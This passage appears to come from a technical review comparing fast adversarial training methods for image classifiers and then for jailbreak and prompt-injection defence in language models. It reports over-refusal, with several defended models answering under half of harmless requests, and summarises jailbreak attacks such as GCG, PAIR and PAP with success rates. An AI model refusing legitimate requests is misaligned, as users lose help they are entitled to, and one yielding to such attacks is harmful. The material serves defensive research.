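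The learning rate may explain part of it. The benchmark's shared rate of 0.1 is well above the 0.04 that Free-8 tolerated in Wong and colleagues' runs. That limit may not apply here because those runs used a different schedule, but identical settings can still favor some methods over others.

Free-m did better in the LIET experiments than in the benchmark, although both used the same network and number of epochs. It reached 47.43% robust accuracy and 81.99% clean accuracy, compared with 44.34% and 75.20% in the benchmark. Its robust accuracy was within about half a point of N-FGSM in the same experiments, but it trailed N-FGSM by 2.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The evidence that Free-m scales poorly to harder datasets is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is much worse on CIFAR-10.

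The benchmark also does not give the number of attack steps in its multi-step runs. Multi-step training took 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM. Based on the number of passes, seven steps should take 4 times as long and ten steps 5.5 times, but work that does not depend on the attack, such as validation, lowers both ratios. The compute count in the LIET experiments implies ten steps, and the benchmark may have used the same number.

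### Time and memory

FGSM-RS-CS does everything that random-start FGSM does and more, yet it finished 78 seconds sooner on CIFAR-10, so differences of about 4% in running time probably reflect the hardware or the code. FGSM-RS-CS is still the best choice on the two CIFAR datasets when compute is limited, because no method that finished in a similar time was as robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took 23% longer than N-FGSM and scored about the same.

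GradAlign's extra compute again brought little benefit at this radius. On CIFAR-10, it took 2.9 times as long as N-FGSM and scored 0.2 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took 4.4 times as long and scored 0.9 points lower.

Methods with similar accuracy differ in memory use. Storing a perturbation for each of the 98,000 Tiny-ImageNet training images takes 4.8 GB at four bytes per value. FGSM-PGI used 14 GB more memory than plain FGSM, enough for about three such sets of perturbations. FGSM-UAP avoids this extra storage by using universal perturbations, as You and Lee note.

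| Method | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10 memory (GB) | Tiny-ImageNet memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 19.55 | 2.54 | 18.57 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 45.35 | 18.23 | 3.66 | 21.21 |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.44 | 18.90 | 1.40 | 4.58 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 19.88 | 1.40 | 4.61 |

Using individual perturbations instead of universal ones added only 0.4 to 0.7 points on the three datasets. LIET, which stores one pattern per class, did at least as well as FGSM-PGI with a quarter of the memory on Tiny-ImageNet.

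### Variation between runs

Most of the leading methods varied little between seeds. The standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.15 points for both LIET and averaged multi-step training, and 0.08 for FGSM-PGI. Random-start FGSM varied by 5.33 points.

ELLE, which penalizes departures from a linear loss, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures, in which case no run was close to the mean. Under the CR attack, ELLE scored 39.77%, about seven points higher. The two attacks gave very similar results on most other methods, which suggests that the CR attack is less reliable on networks with masked gradients.

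A small standard deviation does not prove that training was stable. Plain FGSM varied by only 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, although all three of Pan's repeat runs under the same protocol collapsed around epoch 20. The benchmark's selection rule can return an averaged checkpoint from before the collapse took full effect, which would also explain FGSM's low clean accuracy of 69.17%. Its score of 37.28% results from FGSM combined with averaging and checkpoint selection. A user who kept the final unaveraged weights would get a network with almost no robustness.

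The benchmark's Tiny-ImageNet results have no entry for N-AAER, which combines N-FGSM's noise with the AAER penalty. Pan lists N-AAER at 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65, which suggests that at least one run collapsed.

### Who ran the comparison and what it omits

The two researchers who wrote the benchmark also helped develop LIET, FGSM-UAP and two FGSM-UAP variants, which are four of the six most robust single-step methods on CIFAR-10. They also helped develop the CR attack, and Pan alone developed the later reset method, which roughly matches averaged multi-step training under the same protocol.

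The scores of competing methods show no obvious bias. FGSM-PGI scored higher in the benchmark than in Jia and colleagues' own experiments on all three datasets, and N-FGSM reached 47.77% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.36% in de Jorge and colleagues' shorter runs. Averaging probably accounts for some of these gains. Pan and Yao have released their code and settings, so another group could rerun the full comparison, which would be more convincing than agreement among papers that share an author.

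The benchmark omits YOPO and ATTA, so it cannot rank the main methods for reusing attack computations. It also omits TDAT, a single-step method. In *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, Tong et al. (2024) report that TDAT scores 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than other fast methods under PGD-10.

The most useful run missing from the benchmark is two-step training with averaging. The benchmark's times for FGSM and multi-step training suggest that this run would take roughly 2,550 to 2,850 seconds on CIFAR-10, about as long as LIET or NuAT. De Jorge and colleagues found two-step training 1.5 points more robust than N-FGSM at this radius. If that gain persisted with averaging, two-step training would come close to the best single-step methods without a penalty term to tune. The benchmark also gives every method the same number of epochs, so it does not show how ten-step training would do with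 a third of the epochs, which would take about as much compute as LIET.

### Larger radii and networks

The LIET experiments tested many of the same methods at larger radii and on a WideResNet-28-10, a much wider 28-layer network. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies in percent, and those for the wide network come from single runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 18 layers, 16/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 18 layers, 12/255 | CIFAR-10, wide, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, wide, 8/255 |
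|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-m | 0.00 | 8.42 | 46.30 | 22.20 |
| N-FGSM | 22.50 | 11.11 | 50.31 | 27.17 |
| GradAlign | 15.43 | 8.71 | 50.57 | 10.00 |
| FGSM-PGI | 0.11 | 1.33 | 52.99 | 1.54 |
| NuAT | 0.13 | 5.47 | 52.50 | 12.84 |
| LIET | 25.22 | 11.29 | 53.15 | 27.33 |
| Multi-step, averaged | 25.09 | 12.31 | – | – |

The near tie between single-step methods at 8/255 does not hold here. FGSM-PGI lost almost all its robustness at the larger radii, and also at 8/255 on the wide network with CIFAR-100. N-FGSM, whose benchmark score is unremarkable, avoided collapse in all four settings and nearly matched LIET in two of them. Someone who cannot do several trial runs may reasonably prefer N-FGSM to a method that scored higher on one small network.

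LIET's results at larger radii need some caution. Its developers changed the penalty weight and label smoothing for 16/255 and stopped clipping the perturbation. At that radius on CIFAR-10, LIET was as robust as averaged multi-step training but classified only 52.72% of clean images correctly, compared with 71.10% for the multi-step training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, likewise warn that the loss of clean accuracy worsens as the radius grows.

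The wide-network experiments have no multi-step baseline, so they cannot show whether the gap between fast and multi-step training grows with network size. Jia and colleagues' results suggest it might, since FGSM-PGI beat multi-step training on their 18-layer network but not on their wide one. Neither the benchmark nor the LIET experiments include a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

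## Does the saving carry over to language models?

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training can make jailbreaks less likely to succeed, but the inner maximization is much harder when the attack must be text, which the models read as tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Tokens and embeddings

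Tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. An attacker who appends 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ strings to choose from. The gradient is only a rough guide to which strings will work, so the attacker has to search by running the model on many candidates. R2D2, introduced in 2024 alongside HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, trains a model on the results of such searches. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 takes 2,570 forward and backward computations per attacked prompt.

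A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. These numbers are continuous, so a trainer can perturb them with PGD, just like pixel values. Ten ascent steps take 20 computations, less than a hundredth as many as R2D2 uses. But most perturbed embeddings match no real token, so the saving is useful only if the resulting robustness also holds against adversarial text.

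### FreeLB

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, adapted Free-m to transformers that classify text or answer multiple-choice questions. For a minibatch with embeddings X, FreeLB-K works as follows:

1. Draw a small random perturbation δ.
2. Run one pass at X + δ. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total, then move δ a fixed distance along the input gradient. If δ is now longer than the radius, shorten it.
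3. Repeat step 2 until there have been K passes, then take one descent step using the total.

FreeLB keeps the weights fixed during the attack, which avoids the stale perturbations of Free-m. But it updates the weights only once every K passes, while Free-m updates them on every pass. Unlike FreeLB, Free-m can therefore make fewer sweeps through the data without losing updates. Over the same number of sweeps, FreeLB-3 takes three times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning.

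FreeLB also never trains on the result of its last ascent step. FreeLB-3 trains on the random start and on the perturbations after one and two steps. Ordinary 2-step training also needs three passes but trains only on the final perturbation. The "free" gradients therefore give FreeLB more perturbed examples per update but don't reduce the number of passes.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in each pass, can bring the staleness back because each ascent step then increases the loss of a different network. Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts switched off for all K steps, which raised FreeLB's scores by 0.5 to 1.8 points on three tasks.

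On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the test score of BERT-base, an early transformer, from 78.3 to 79.4. The larger RoBERTa's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with seven FreeLB models combined for each task. These scores measure ordinary accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers in image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also compared FreeLB with YOPO, placing YOPO's split after the first transformer block so that its frozen gradient would do more than lengthen the step. FreeLB scored about a point higher on three tasks, but the gap seemed to shrink when YOPO took longer steps.

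The FreeLB paper measured robustness only against changes to the embeddings. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, a 2,000-step attack typically raised the loss by 0.00030 after FreeLB, 0.00047 after PGD training and 0.00051 after ordinary fine-tuning. Each attack's radius was small enough that the FreeLB model still answered correctly, so the test measures how flat the loss is near the original text, not how often a real attack would succeed.

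### Training on harmful requests

Xhonneux and colleagues used ascent on embeddings to defend chat models against jailbreaks. Each training example has a harmful prompt x, a refusal y and a harmful answer h. The attack looks for the perturbation within the radius that makes h most likely. Their method, CAT, then takes a descent step on a weighted sum of three terms:

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ) − log p(a | q)

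Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and q and a are an ordinary question and its answer. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The third is meant to keep the model helpful, since a model that refused everything would do well on the other two. Danskin's theorem would not apply to this update even with an exact attack, because the attack maximizes only the probability of h, while the descent step also depends on y.

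A second method, CAPO, uses no ordinary questions. It trains the model to prefer y to h more strongly than the original model did, by a set margin, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior.

R2D2 needed 165.6 million forward and backward computations in total, CAPO 552,960 and CAT 234,000. R2D2 therefore needed 299 times as many as CAPO, the figure that Xhonneux and colleagues cite, and about 700 times as many as CAT. CAPO and CAT use an attack that needs less computation, which accounts for a factor of 128.5. The rest comes from shorter training, as R2D2 attacked 64,000 prompts, compared with 23,040 for CAPO and 6,240 for CAT.

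The saving in GPU time is much less certain. *MixAT* (2025) lists 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and 13 for CAT on a 7-billion-parameter model, a factor of only ten. One likely reason the factor is not larger is that a GPU can evaluate many candidate texts at once, which a count of computations doesn't reflect. GPU time also depends on the code. Xhonneux and colleagues' timing of 3.2 seconds per update implies that a CAT run takes about 42 minutes on one GPU, far less than the 13 hours in *MixAT*.

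They tested each model on 40 harmful requests with three text attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens to the request, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce more natural-looking prompts. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and each model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | Original | 70.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 5.76 |
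| | CAT | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | Original | 25.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 | 8.14 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 7.39 |
| | CAPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.53 |
| Mistral, 7B | Original | 87.5 | 65.0 | 90.0 | 6.74 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 5.81 |

The paper's claim of up to 100% robustness is based on Phi-3-mini with CAPO, but a fourth attack succeeded against that model on 17.5% of requests. Helpfulness fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points in these runs. Phi-3-mini with CAT also answered only 65% of a set of harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, down from 97.5%. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them.

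Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40. The gain on this model therefore depended on the attack's ascent steps.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb four layers spread through the network, each with its own radius. They hoped this would remove harmful behavior more thoroughly than perturbing embeddings, because later layers represent more abstract features.

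One backward pass computes the gradient at every layer it goes through, just as it gives Free-m both of its gradients, so perturbing several layers needs no additional passes. Embedding training took nine times as many passes as refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without attacking it, and adding LAT did not change that number.

On Llama-3-8B, refusal training alone lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding embedding and latent attacks lowered it to 0.9%, so most of the reduction came without gradient ascent. However, refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method lowered it to 3.3%. The combined model scored 61.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 63.9% for refusal training alone. No Llama-3 run used embedding attacks without latent attacks, so the contribution of the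 latent attacks is unknown.

In experiments on the older Llama-2, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. This again suggests that counting passes overstates the compute saved over text searches.

### Does the robustness hold against real prompts?

Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models. All the models were versions of Gemma, and GCG was the only text attack, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of prompts.

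*MixAT* tests more attacks and finds that the robustness transfers unevenly. On Llama-3-8B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but left PAIR's almost unchanged, at 70% compared with 67.5%. GCG leaves the wording of the request intact, while PAIR can rewrite it completely. A small radius around the original embeddings probably covers few of these rewrites.

Training on real text doesn't solve this by itself. R2D2 trains on GCG strings. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained this way resisted every GCG attack, but PAP, which rephrases requests persuasively, succeeded 65% of the time. Training only on PAP examples had the opposite result, with PAP succeeding 2.5% of the time and GCG 55%. As with FGSM-trained image classifiers, each model resisted the attack it was trained on much better than others.

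MixAT, the paper's method, starts from PAP examples in about half of its minibatches and takes its ascent steps on their embeddings. The table below shows results for four models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of seven tests succeeded, and the second is the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
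|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 / 98.8 | 90.0 / 98.0 | 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 98.8 |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5 / 50.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 82.5 / 42.0 |
| LAT, retrained | 97.5 / 93.2 | 67.5 / 84.4 | 75.0 / 78.8 | – |
| PAP examples only | 77.5 / 94.0 | 70.0 / 84.4 | 85.0 / 71.6 | 100 / 92.0 |
| MixAT | 15.0 / 74.0 | 25.0 / 40.0 | 15.0 / 40.4 | 7.5 / 47.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5 / 56.4 | 15.0 / 47.6 | 5.0 / 46.8 | – |

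MixAT was far more robust than either kind of training alone. The starting point of the perturbation seems to matter, as it does in single-step image training, because a variant that trained on PAP examples and embedding perturbations separately did worse. Attacks on that variant succeeded for 22.5% of harmful requests on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3-8B. However, MixAT refused more than half of the harmless requests on three of the four models, so part of its robustness may come from refusing too much. The test may also have been unfavorable to LAT, since Sheshadri and colleagues' own Llama-3 model did better than the retrained one. Attacks on their model succeeded for 40.0% of harmful requests, and it answered 63.6% of harmless ones.

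Scores from different papers are even harder to compare for language models than for images. For R2D2 under the PAIR attack, Xhonneux and colleagues report 60% in a table and 40% in their text, while *MixAT* reports 7.5%. The two papers may have used different samples of requests, and PAIR relies on other language models, so its strength can vary with its setup.

Small changes to embeddings can also break a model trained to resist them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) finds that unrestricted embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every defense it tested. The successful embeddings had nearly the same length and direction as the originals, so the radius is a poor measure of an attack's strength. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theory of why adversarial training on embeddings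 still helps against text attacks and relates the benefit to the training radius.

### Searching for text and storing the results

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, studied a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for its user. They found ascent on embeddings fast but ineffective, so they searched for text instead, making up to 240 attempts for each of 19,157 training examples. They also used a new training loss. On Llama-3.1-8B, three attacks not used in training succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% against an earlier defense trained on fixed attacks. Average scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

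The search-based run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, plus the calls to commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks. Chen and colleagues then reused the stored attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, in 56 GPU-hours. The average attack success rate was 9.2%, down from 92.6% with the earlier defense.

Stored attacks worked less well in the *MixAT* experiments, where computing them all in advance on the original model raised the share of broken requests from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues' stored attacks may have worked better because they came from a model that was becoming more robust as it trained, so they included attacks that worked against a partly defended model. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also address different threats. Chen and colleagues did not run a new attack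 search for the 27-billion-parameter model, so how much robustness it lost from reusing attacks is unknown.

### Ascent steps and model size

The evidence on how many embedding steps are needed comes from one small experiment. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma using CAPO with a single full-radius step. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. The difference is four requests out of 40, too few to show that one step is better. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests fell by 0.6 to 2 points more than with ten steps.

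By the paper's formulas, going from ten steps to one would cut CAPO's computation by 75% and CAT's by 48%. CAT would save less because it uses more of its compute on ordinary questions. The run gave no sign of catastrophic overfitting, but the researchers tested it only with GCG. Checking for the failure that occurs in image classifiers would require a multi-step embedding attack on the finished model.

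Training time grows roughly in proportion to model size. MixAT took 2.1 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, 6 for 14 billion and 10.5 for 32 billion, all on the same type of GPU. Using GCG attacks in 10% of the training examples made training take about eight times as long at 7 and 14 billion parameters. It also lowered the share of requests on which an attack succeeded, from 15% to 7.5% at 7 billion parameters and from 15% to 5% at 14 billion. Embedding attacks should therefore save more GPU-hours on larger models, though not necessarily a larger share of the total.

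*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and its results agree with earlier evidence that size alone does not consistently improve robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cautions that experiments with a few model sizes and fixed compute support only limited conclusions, because giving the attacker or defender more compute could change the result.

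### Which parts of the image dispute reappear

Nearly the same dispute over shortened schedules arises with language models. MixAT takes less total time than CAT on Zephyr, but only because it makes 300 updates instead of 760, and each update takes about 50% longer. Comparing the two at equal numbers of updates would show how much robustness comes from MixAT's starting points, and comparing them at equal GPU time would show whether those starting points are worth the extra compute.

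Weak attacks can also overstate robustness in language models, though gradient masking is less of a concern than attacks that the training doesn't cover. Models trained with CAT or LAT may resist the embedding perturbations used in training and still fail against text that those perturbations don't represent. More ascent steps within the same radius would not fix this. Researchers usually agree on the radius for image classifiers and disagree about how thoroughly to search it, but for language models they first have to decide which changes to the text the training should cover.

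In language models, the trade-off can appear as fewer harmless requests answered rather than lower clean accuracy, so a multiple-choice test alone can miss nearly all of the loss. After MixAT training, Qwen2.5-32B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed within half a point of the original, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

FreeLB, CAT and LAT all finish their attack before changing the weights, so the question of whether simultaneous updates solve the same problem doesn't arise for them. Those updates are Free-m's main shortcut, and they remain largely untested for defending chat models against jailbreaks.
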